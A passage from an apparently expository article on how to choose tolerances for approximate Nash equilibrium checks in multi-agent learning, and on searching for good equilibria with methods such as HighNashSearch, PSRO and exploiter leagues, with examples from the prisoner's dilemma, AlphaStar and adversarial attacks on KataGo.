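| Total over ten rounds | 20 | 2 |
| Average per round | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average per round, rescaled so that 5 becomes 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
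| Total, with each round worth 10% less than the one before | 13.0 | 0.77 |

At a tolerance of 0.5, the unconditional cooperators pass on one of these four scales and the punishing pair on two.

Discounting, as in the last row, is common in games with no fixed end. Each reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, where γ is slightly below 1. With rewards between −1 and 1, the deviation gain can be as large as 2/(1 − γ), or 200 if γ is 0.99, as Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr note in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026). Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average per step, so when γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.06 on the total is a tolerance of 0.0006 per step.

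Percentages have a different problem, because they depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. In the electricity market that Xu and colleagues simulated, generator 9 raised its daily profit of $201,244 by $2,548, or 1.27%. If it also had fixed costs of $100,000 a day, the same $2,548 would be 2.5% of its profit, but its incentive to deviate would be the same.

When exploitability is an average over n agents, as in Fan and Farina's work, one agent can gain up to n times the average. To guarantee that none of twenty agents can gain more than 0.05, the tester would have to bring the average down to 0.0025.

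### Cooperation in a long dilemma

If two agents cooperate until either defects, each can gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, however long the game lasts. Averaged over N rounds, that gain is 2/N per round. At a tolerance of 0.06 per round, the pair fails the check in a 33-round game, where the gain is 0.061, and passes in a 34-round game, where it is 0.059. Mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the 34-round game, although in every exact equilibrium both agents defect throughout and earn 1 point a round.

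To see why, suppose an exact equilibrium included some cooperation, and take the last round in which either agent might cooperate. An agent that cooperates there would gain at least 1 by defecting instead. It would lose nothing afterwards, because both agents defect in the later rounds and an agent that defects always gets at least 1. So the profile wasn't an equilibrium. By the same argument, a deterministic profile with any cooperation has a deviation gain of at least 1/N per round. In the 34-round game, a tolerance below 0.029 would reject every such profile.

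At 0.06, full cooperation is only one of many outcomes that pass. The agents could instead cooperate for the first k rounds and defect from then on, with an early defection by either one ending the cooperation at once. The best deviation is to defect in round k, which again gains 2. Every k from 0 to 34 therefore passes, and the agents' average payoff can range from 1 to 3. A tester who knows only that a profile passed at 0.06 can't tell whether the agents cooperate always, half the time or never.

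The economist Roy Radner found in 1980 that the same thing can happen in an industry. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* uses Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Radner's firms play this game a fixed number of times and accept close-to-optimal responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, it has approximate equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms compared with the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to the competitive outcome.

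### Plausible behavior or an artifact of the tolerance

Economists disagree about whether anyone would really behave this way. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) explains one argument that they would, which comes from Radner's later work on the prisoner's dilemma. In this argument, an agent that doesn't know when its partner plans to stop cooperating decides to cooperate until the next-to-last round, unless the partner defects first.

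If the partner stops cooperating after round k, the best response is to defect in round k. An agent that waits earns 2 less in round k and 1 less in the next round, when it cooperates alone. So waiting loses at most 3 in total, whatever the partner does. Defecting from the start against a partner who would have cooperated to the end loses 2N − 2 in a game of N rounds. Over 34 rounds, an agent can lose at most 0.09 per round by waiting and 1.94 by defecting at once, so an agent that is unsure about its partner has a good reason to wait.

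Friedman and Oprea tested this with students who played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. When players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the 60 seconds were split into eight rounds, the rate was less than half that, and when players chose only once, it was near zero. In further sessions with between 2 and 60 rounds, cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds got shorter, as a theory based on approximate equilibria had predicted.

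Players earned 5 cents per point of their average payoff over the rounds, and mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points a round. At the lowest temptation payoff in the study, 14 points, defecting only in the last of 60 rounds would have added a third of a cent to a payment of 50 cents. In a two-round game, defecting only in the last round would have added 10 cents.

These results show that people often ignore small gains, but the players may have had other reasons to cooperate. In earlier experiments with ten rounds, most experienced players cooperated at first, began to defect around the fifth round and rarely cooperated after the eighth. Neither constant defection nor cooperation until the last round fits that pattern. Friedman and Oprea mention altruism and uncertainty about the partner's type as possible explanations, but cite a 1996 study that found both inadequate.

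Trained agents may also be less likely than students to ignore a third of a cent. A Q-learner in the last round compares a reward of 5 with a reward of 3, and the length of the game doesn't change that difference. Once one agent has learned to defect in the last round, its partner can gain 3 by starting to defect one round earlier. In the 34-round game that gain is 0.088 per round, so a single deviation within the 0.06 tolerance has led to a profile that fails the check. If both agents keep responding in this way, they end up defecting from the first round, and each earns 34 points instead of 102. A pass at 0.06 is a reason to expect cooperation to continue only if the agents have stopped learning or have some reason to ignore gains of that size.

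Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, object to measuring the gain from the start of the game. In their version of the dilemma, players discount later payoffs, and when one player defects on a cooperator, the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 3. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, a gain of 1 sixty rounds later is worth only 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046 in the first round. Cooperation therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.05, even though the player can gain the full 1 when that round arrives.

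They therefore require that no player can gain more than ε from any point in the game onwards, with the gain valued at that point. For any ε below 1, constant defection is then the only approximate equilibrium of their dilemma, however long the game. They also show that in any fixed finite game, the two ways of measuring are equivalent when ε is small enough, at least for deterministic strategies. Radner obtained cooperation at arbitrarily small tolerances only by making the game longer as the tolerance shrank.

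The result also depends on how one averages payoffs. Mailath and colleagues point out that Radner considered players who look at their average payoff over the remaining rounds. In a 100-round dilemma with the payoffs used here and a tolerance of 0.06, the gain of 2, averaged this way, is within the tolerance as long as at least 34 rounds remain, counting the current one, so cooperation can last through round 67 but not to the end.

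The appropriate measure depends on when the agents can change their strategies. If a company must commit to a bidding program before a year of auctions begins, it cares about the gain over the whole year. If the program can replan before every auction, the tester should measure the gain from each auction onward.

### Large gains in rare situations

A gain can also look small because it arises only in an unlikely situation. Suppose a car crosses an intersection successfully except in the 1% of episodes when an ambulance approaches. In those episodes it always fails, although a different strategy would always succeed. Its deviation gain is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.05.

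With payoffs from 0 to 1, this tolerance allows an agent to do anything in situations that together have a probability of 5% or less, provided that no agent can make those situations more likely. For the same reason, the gain to a bidder who already knows its value (the ex interim gain) can exceed the average gain.

To be sure of rejecting a strategy that could gain more than 0.05 when an ambulance appears, the tester would need an overall tolerance of 0.0005. The margin δ for estimation error would have to shrink in proportion, and the check would need about 10,000 times as many samples, because the number of samples grows with 1/δ². Starting episodes with the ambulance already approaching, and applying the tolerance of 0.05 to those alone, takes far fewer samples. The tester has to think of the ambulance first, though, and there is a 37% chance that none appears in 100 ordinary episodes.

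### Similar payoffs from different strategies

Suppose an agent chooses between two options worth 1 and 0.95, whatever the other agents do. In an exact equilibrium, it always takes the first. At a tolerance of 0.05, it may mix the two in any proportion, or even always take the second. For the check to ensure that the agent takes the better option at least 90% of the time, the tolerance must be at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

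An approximate equilibrium can also include very bad actions if the agent takes them rarely enough. If an agent has a 0.95 probability of choosing an action worth 1 and a 0.05 probability of choosing an action worth 0, its deviation gain is 0.05, the same as if it always chose an action worth 0.95.

A stricter definition, the ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, separates these two cases. It requires every action that an agent takes with positive probability to earn within ε of the best response. With ε = 0.05, the agent that always takes the option worth 0.95 passes, but the agent that sometimes takes the worthless one fails. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) notes that every ε-well-supported equilibrium is also an ε-Nash equilibrium, but some ε-Nash equilibria are not ε-well-supported.

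A tester can get from the weaker condition to the stricter one by starting with a much smaller tolerance. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proves that an ε²/8-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game can yield an ε-well-supported one in polynomial time. For ε = 0.1 and payoffs from 0 to 1, the argument can run as follows:

1. Each player's deviation gain is at most 0.1²/8 = 0.00125.
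2. Actions that fall more than 0.05 short of the best response therefore have a total probability of at most 0.00125/0.05 = 0.025. Otherwise, replacing them with the best response would gain more than 0.00125.
3. Remove these actions from both players' strategies and give their probability to the remaining ones. This changes the payoff of each of the other player's actions by at most 0.025, and so changes the difference between any two of them by at most 0.05.
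4. The remaining actions were at most 0.05 short of the best response, so they are now at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 short.

With more players, the actions removed from several of them can affect each player's payoffs. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) gives a result of order n√ε for n players. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) replaces n with the number of other players who directly affect any one player's payoff, which may be far smaller in a large network.

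The stricter definition is hard for trained agents to meet because neural networks usually give every available action some positive probability. An action that is 0.3 worse than the best response makes the profile fail at a tolerance of 0.1, even if the agent takes it only once in a million decisions. The tester can remove actions whose probability is below some threshold, but this creates a different profile, which the tester must also check.

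### Almost at equilibrium, but far from one

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish between a profile that is almost at equilibrium, where no player can gain much by deviating, and one that is near an equilibrium, where every probability is close to its value in some exact equilibrium. They had noted in an earlier version that a profile near enough to an exact equilibrium always has small deviation gains. But with three or more players, a profile can have extremely small gains and still be far from every exact equilibrium.

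Their proof uses a family of four-player games, each with a single exact equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the first player takes two of its actions with probabilities in the ratio of t to 2t, where t is the result of starting with ½ and squaring it m times. The fourth player guesses which of the two the first player will take. It receives 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, and its guess doesn't affect anyone else's payoff.

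In the only exact equilibrium, the fourth player always guesses the likelier action. If it always guesses the other action instead, it loses less than t. With m = 10, t is 1/2¹⁰²⁴, or about 5.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, so no tester could measure what the player would gain by switching back to its equilibrium guess.

Finding a profile near an equilibrium is correspondingly hard. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for three or more players, approximating even one probability in an equilibrium to within a fixed error below ½ is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. That problem is to decide whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, for given whole numbers. The two sides can be so close that nobody knows how many digits are needed to compare them. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, researchers had been trying since the 1970s to show that the problem is even in NP.

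In two-player games, for any distance r, there is a tolerance at which every approximate equilibrium lies within r of an exact one. The number of digits needed to write that tolerance grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of digits in r. But a tolerance that takes a hundred decimal places to write may still be far too small to test. In the 34-round dilemma, which has only two players, agents who do the opposite of the equilibrium in every round still pass at a tolerance of 0.06.

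A tester who cares about a particular behavior, such as how often the agents cooperate, should therefore measure it directly.

### What a zero-sum player can count on

In two-player zero-sum games, a small tolerance guarantees something useful, whatever the strategies look like. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when it plays x and its opponent plays y, and let v be the value of the game to the first player. Suppose (x, y) passes the check with a tolerance of ε for each player.

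1. By playing an exact equilibrium strategy, the first player could earn at least v against any y. It gains at most ε by deviating, so its present payoff u(x, y) is at least v − ε.
2. The opponent also gains at most ε by deviating. Its gain is the first player's loss, so no y′ can push the first player's payoff below u(x, y) − ε.
3. Therefore u(x, y′) ≥ v − 2ε for every opposing strategy y′.

The same argument with the roles reversed bounds the opponent's losses. In poker, if both players alternate seats so that v is 0, a pair of strategies that passes at 0.01 big blinds per hand can lose at most 0.02 big blinds per hand on average to anyone.

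The factor of 2 is necessary. In the following game, the entries are the first player's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **First player plays up** | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| **First player plays down** | 0 | 0 |

The game's value is 0, because the first player can always play down. If the candidate profile is up and left, each player can gain exactly 0.01 by switching. But up earns the first player −0.02 if the second player plays right.

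Because the guarantee holds against every opponent, a player can use a strategy from one approximate equilibrium even if the opponent uses a strategy from another. In other games, players who follow different equilibria can do badly, even if both equilibria are exact. In the game with two communications standards, a firm earns nothing if it follows the old-standard equilibrium while its partner follows the new-standard one.

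### Harm to others

In a two-player zero-sum game, a deviator's gain equals its opponent's loss, so a bound on the gain also bounds the harm. If all agents share the same payoff, an agent can hurt the others only by hurting itself equally. Most games are of neither kind, and in them a deviator's gain has no fixed relation to the deviation's effect on the other agents.

The cooperators who punish defection show how far apart the two can be. If one agent is the first to defect in a 34-round game, the totals change as follows:

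| First defection in round | Change for the defector | Change for its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | +2 | −3 |
| 33 | 0 | −5 |
| 32 | −2 | −7 |
| 1 | −64 | −69 |

Defecting in round 33 earns 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, so the defector has no reason to prefer either. The partner loses 5. If the partner's payoffs were multiplied by a thousand, it would lose 5,000, and the defector's gains from deviating would be the same.

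The tolerance can't bound this harm, even at ε = 0, because the definition of an equilibrium doesn't cover how a deviation changes the other agents' payoffs. Side effects can also be good, as when generator 9's retrained strategy raised the other generators' total profit.

A tester can look for harmful deviations by modifying the frozen-opponent test so that the learner is trained to lower another agent's payoff while losing no more than c of its own. In the dilemma with c = 0, the most harmful deviation is to defect in round 33. With c = 2, the learner can defect in round 32 and lower the partner's payoff by 7. As in the ordinary test, the result is only a lower bound.

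### Choosing the tolerance

A sensible starting point for the tolerance is the cost to an agent of deviating, in the same units and over the same period as the payoffs. Suppose a power company would have to spend $50,000 to develop a new bidding strategy and expects to use it for 100 days before market conditions change. The strategy is worth developing only if it gains more than $500 a day, so $500 a day is a reasonable tolerance. Generator 9's gain of $2,548 a day is well above that, even though it sounds small as a percentage (1.27%).

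Deviating profitably may take less effort over time. Once someone has found a profitable deviation, others can copy it much more easily, and an agent that keeps learning after deployment can make each new attempt with almost no extra effort. In those cases the tolerance should be close to zero.

Errors in the model limit how much it helps to tighten the tolerance. Mailath and colleagues point out that analysts can rarely be sure that a model's payoffs are exactly right, and that an exact equilibrium of the real game may be only an approximate equilibrium of the model. If the model's expected payoffs are off by up to b, a deviation gain can be off by up to 2b, because it is the difference between two payoffs. A tolerance below 2b might therefore reject an exact equilibrium of the real game, and a profile that passes in the model at ε may have a real gain of up to ε + 2b. With b = 0.02, tightening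 the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the bound on the real gain only from 0.06 to 0.05.

A strict tolerance can also be hard to meet. According to Deligkas and colleagues, the best polynomial-time algorithms for general two-player games in 2022 guaranteed a tolerance of just over 1/3 for ε-Nash equilibria and just over 1/2 for well-supported ones, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Particular games are often much easier, and training may find far better profiles, but a designer who insists on 0.001 may end up without a profile to deploy.

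The more harm a deviation could do, the more cautious the tester should be when estimating the cost. If the power company's development costs might be anywhere from $10,000 to $50,000, a tester who only wants realistic prices in a simulation could use the middle of that range. But if a deviation could cause a blackout, the tester should assume the lowest cost, which gives a tolerance of $100 a day.

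When a deviation would do serious harm, the designer should require that the deviator lose by it, rather than just gain little, and the loss should be at least large enough to cover errors in the payoffs. In the 34-round dilemma, a penalty of 3 for being the first to defect in round 34 turns the gain of 2 into a loss of 1. But an agent could still defect in round 33 without losing anything, so the designer must also add a penalty of at least 1 for that round. With both penalties in place, an agent loses at least 1 by defecting first in any round.

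## Using the check inside a search for good strategies

A designer usually wants to search many possible profiles for one that gives the agents high payoffs and also passes the check at the chosen tolerance. The search can only return profiles that some procedure has proposed, and every extra candidate is another chance for a bad profile to pass by mistake.

### Proposing candidates and checking them in order

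VerifyNash, the punishment test described earlier, is the second half of a search that Jothimurugan and colleagues call HighNashSearch. The first half proposes the candidates. It can't try every deterministic profile, because even a game with ten states, three steps and four agents with two actions each can have around 16¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10¹²⁰. HighNashSearch uses the structure of the agents' tasks to choose a much smaller set:

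1. Break each agent's task into a graph of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another.
2. For every group of agents, combine their graphs. A path through the combined graph is one order in which the group's members could complete their tasks.
3. For each link in a path, use Q-learning to train all the agents as a single cooperative learner that tries to reach the next subgoals.
4. Join the learned strategies along each complete path. The result is a candidate profile, which only has to remember which link it has reached.
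5. Simulate every candidate and rank them by the average payoff over all agents.
6. Run VerifyNash on the candidates in that order, and return the first one that passes, together with its punishments.

Because the search goes through every group, it can propose profiles in which some agents fail. In the top candidates for the four-car task, three cars succeed while the black car waits. VerifyNash rejects the candidate described earlier, and the search eventually returns a profile in which the black and blue cars succeed.

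If the ranking is accurate, the returned profile has the highest average payoff of all the candidates that pass the check. But ranking by average payoff places a profile in which two agents always succeed and a third always fails (0.67) above one in which all three succeed 60% of the time (0.60). A designer who cares most about the worst-off agent could rank by the lowest payoff instead, without changing the check.

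### Two equilibria with payoffs of 1 and 0

Jothimurugan and colleagues ran HighNashSearch ten times on each task and compared it with two other methods. One, Nash value iteration, estimates the environment and then works backwards from the last step, choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each step. The other runs Q-learning for all the agents in parallel. The table gives the average payoff, with the largest deviation gain found for any agent in brackets:

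| Task | HighNashSearch | Nash value iteration | Parallel Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1, 3 cars | 0.33 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.51) |
| Intersection 2, 4 cars | 0.55 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| Intersection 3, 4 cars | 0.49 (0.00) | 0.45 (0.00) | 0.11 (0.22) |
| Intersection 4, 3 cars | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.23 (0.39) |
| Intersection 5, 5 cars | 0.58 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.01) | Timed out |
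| Single lane, 3 agents | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.44 (0.55) |

The gains come from searching with Q-learning while the opponents are frozen, so they are lower bounds. They are also averages over runs, and on the second intersection task the standard deviation was 0.02, so at least one run probably had a gain well above 0.01.

The last row is from the hardest of six tasks on a straight track. Agent 0 should reach the midpoint before agent 1, agents 1 and 2 should reach the end before agent 0, and all three should reach the end. HighNashSearch found a profile in which all three agents succeed, while Nash value iteration found one in which they all fail. The check measured a gain of 0.00 for both. Failure can be an equilibrium here because the task needs all three agents, so an agent that moves alone while the other two stay at the start achieves nothing.

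Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that choosing the best equilibrium at each step doesn't prevent this, because a choice that looks best for one step may not be best for the whole episode. A designer who only asks whether a profile passes the check has no reason to prefer either profile.

HighNashSearch can also miss good equilibria. On the fourth intersection task, Nash value iteration averaged 0.98 in the four runs that finished within 24 hours, compared with 0.90 for HighNashSearch. In some of its runs, HighNashSearch therefore seems to have missed a better equilibrium than the one it returned.

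Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a clearer case in the second intersection task, where three cars can succeed in equilibrium if the blue car waits for the two behind it. HighNashSearch never generates this profile, so it returns one in which two cars succeed.

The candidates' training probably explains the omission. A single learner controls all four cars, so it can keep the black car still and gains nothing by making the blue car block it. The learned profile works only while the black car stays still, and VerifyNash can replace the other cars' behavior only after a deviation, when it may be too late to close the gap. A better check wouldn't help, so the designer would have to propose candidates that already make deviation difficult, for example by letting the black car try to cross during training.

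### Twenty chances to make a mistake

Suppose a check wrongly passes a bad candidate 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If a search tests 20 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With 100 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. A search that returns the first profile to pass will therefore almost never reach a good profile ranked 101st. Ranking by payoff makes this situation likely, because the profiles with the highest payoffs often require an agent to give up something it could take. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two unconditional cooperators rank at the top and have a deviation gain of 20.

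If the mistakes come from sampling, the tester can divide the allowed error among the candidates. With a 5% total and 20 candidates, each check may be wrong at most 0.25% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about twice as many episodes per check as allowing each one a 5% error. A tester who doesn't know how many candidates there will be can allow an error of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the kth one. These allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and never add up to more than 5%. Neither method requires the mistakes to be independent.

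HighNashSearch avoids dividing the error for deviation payoffs among candidates by using one estimate of the environment for all of them. Suppose the payoff from deviating in each of 20 candidates depends on how often a car succeeds when it enters a junction. Estimating that probability once leaves only one chance of an unlucky result, instead of the 20 that would come from running a separate experiment for each candidate. If the estimate is accurate, so are the deviation payoffs for all 20 candidates.

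With enough samples, the same is true of a whole environment. The designer may also use the estimate to find new candidates, because the error bound already covers every candidate within the assumed memory limit.

A learned deviator gives no such guarantee. If it can't find a certain kind of weakness, it will pass every candidate whose only weaknesses are of that kind, however often the tester repeats the check. A search through enough candidates is therefore likely to end with one whose weaknesses the deviator can't find.

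### Adding each deviation to the game

Instead of rejecting a profile when it fails, a search can use the deviation to improve it. The double oracle algorithm, which dates from 2003, does this in two-player games:

1. Start with a small set of strategies for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game in which the players may use only those strategies.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, this time allowing every strategy in the full game.
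4. Add the new best responses to the sets and return to step 2. Stop when neither player has a new one.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the method to large games by training the responses with reinforcement learning and estimating the restricted game's payoffs by simulation (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*). Each round includes a frozen-opponent test, because how much a new response raises a player's current payoff is a lower bound on that player's deviation gain.

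The profile doesn't necessarily improve from one round to the next. In McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, an example with three strategies shows why. The following payoffs to the first player reproduce its results:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
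| **Player plays B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Player plays C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with only A. Each could gain 1 by switching to B, so the gains sum to 2. Once both have B, they both play it in the restricted game's equilibrium because B beats A. Each could then gain 2 by switching to C, so the gains sum to 4. The algorithm reaches an equilibrium of the full game, such as both playing C, only after it adds C.

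In large games, designers usually have to stop before the algorithm finishes, and in this example a designer who stopped after the second round would have a worse profile than at the start. McAleer and colleagues therefore propose an "anytime" version. It limits one player at a time to its current set of strategies, lets the opponent use any strategy, and finds the mix that loses least in the worst case. With A and B available, that mix is two thirds A and one third B. No opponent can win more than 2/3 against it, so the gains sum to 4/3. This sum never rises from one round to the next when the calculations are exact, but it can rise when the responses are learned.

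### Stopping when no new response helps

With exact best responses, when the search stops because each player's set already contains a best response to the other's current strategy, the profile is an equilibrium of the full game. The players are at an equilibrium of the restricted game, so neither gains by switching to anything in its own set, including that best response. No strategy outside the set does better than a best response, so neither player gains by switching to one. If each response is only within ε of the best, and neither player gains by switching to its response, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

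But a learner's failure to produce a new response doesn't show that its responses are that good. Suppose the learner in the example above can't discover C. When both players use B, the best response it can find is B itself, which is already in the set. The algorithm stops and reports a gain of 0, although each player could gain 2.

Bighashdel and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to make PSRO more efficient. Standard PSRO trains a separate response for each agent in every round. They instead recorded one batch of episodes in which all the agents followed their current strategies, and trained every agent's response on it. Their method worked almost as well as standard PSRO in Kuhn poker, where the recorded episodes covered the whole game. In the larger Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher exploitability because the episodes left out situations that only a deviator would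 reach.

Letting the agents explore while recording the data largely fixed this. The best version came close to standard PSRO with half as many training episodes. Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. If the agents explore with probability q, payoffs span a range R, and each response is within ε of the best one against the exploring opponents, then the profile at termination is an (ε + 2Rq)-Nash equilibrium.

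The best version used q = 0.5, so 2Rq equals R, the largest gain possible in any game with that range. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at that setting. The evidence for the method in poker comes from calculating the gains exactly afterwards.

Even a correct proof of equilibrium doesn't rule out a better equilibrium. In the game with two communications standards, suppose both firms start with only the old one. The best response to the old standard is the old standard, so double oracle stops in the first round with a true equilibrium that gives each firm a payoff of 1. It never adds the new standard, which would give each firm a payoff of 2 if both used it.

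### Exploiters as training partners

AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a "league" that included learned deviators. DeepMind (2019), the company that built it, compares them to friends who help a player improve by exposing flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the league's members:

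- **Main agents** are the ones the designers want to use. They train against themselves and all past members of the league, and more often against those that beat them.
- **Main exploiters** train only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Training produced almost 900 saved players in 44 days. The designers periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier agent that had learned by imitating people. This encouraged the exploiters to look for new weaknesses instead of refining the same attack.

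In a simplified experiment, main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1540 against a set of test agents. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. These ratings measure success in matches, so they don't show how much a best response could gain.

Vinyals and colleagues took two other results as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main exploiters' performance fell over time, and the main agents did better against validation agents kept outside the league. The first result could also mean that the exploiters were missing remaining weaknesses. The second is stronger evidence because the main agents had never trained against the validation agents. However, the validation agents had learned to follow particular human strategies, not to beat the finished AlphaStar.

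AlphaStar also placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players in online games under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be if opponents could play it repeatedly. Its main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies.

### Reducing the gain directly

Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, make the deviation gain itself the quantity that training reduces. For a profile π and a set of responses π′, one for each agent, they define

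L(π, π′) = Σ over i of [uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

The largest value of L over all responses is the sum of the deviation gains. Training adjusts the responses to raise L while adjusting the profile to lower it.

A naive version of this search can cycle, as two learners do in matching pennies. When one player's probability of heads crosses ½, the other player's best response switches between heads and tails, and the responder has to learn it again. Martin and Sandholm's first solution is a neural network that takes the whole profile as input and outputs a response, so it can learn different responses to different profiles. Their second is to keep ten responses per player and adjust the profile against whichever does best. The other nine keep learning, but with less weight, so that they don't become useless. In a three-player version of matching pennies, both solutions converged, while every other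 method compared diverged.

For any set of responses, L is at most the true sum of gains. A decrease in L can therefore mean that the profile has fewer weaknesses or that the responses have become worse at finding them. Martin and Sandholm give conditions under which training reaches an equilibrium. The responses' errors must shrink fast enough, and the true sum of gains must be a convex function of the profile. The second condition holds in some games, including two-player zero-sum games with a finite table of payoffs, but Martin and Sandholm have no general proof that the first one holds.

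### A deviator the strategies haven't trained against

Training against a deviator can lead to profiles that the deviator can't exploit but other opponents can. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the deviator never learns to play scissors. Against a player who chooses uniformly at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, the deviator earns 0 on average with either rock or paper. Against a player who chooses paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, it loses an average of 1/3 with either move. Training therefore leads to the second strategy instead of the equilibrium, even though an opponent who always plays scissors would win an average of 2/3 per round against that strategy.

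This is why the final test needs a deviator that had no part in training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference such a deviator can make. The researchers took KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the attacker trained further against the improved KataGo.

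After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker and without access to the programs from the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of its games when KataGo simulated 512 continuations per move, about 31 percentage points more than the 50% that KataGo wins against itself. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the hardened KataGo. The attacker was less effective when KataGo searched more.

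The attackers inside the loop were also a misleading measure of progress. The attacker from the last round could beat the programs from rounds five, six and eight, which had seemed to resist attack better than the others. Tseng and colleagues therefore concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

For their final test in games too large for exact calculation, Bighashdel and colleagues trained three new responders per agent from different random starting points, gave each twice the usual number of episodes and kept the best. These responders differ from the ones used in training only in their starting points and training length, so they could share the same weakness. It is therefore worth adding a responder trained with a different algorithm. A tester can also start one search from the strongest exploiter found during training, since it may need only a small change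 to work again.

If the profile fails, the designer will probably want to train it against the deviation that beat it. That deviator then becomes part of training, so the revised profile needs to be checked against a new one. A designer who repeats this until some version passes is again selecting among many candidates, so the report should include the number of attempts.
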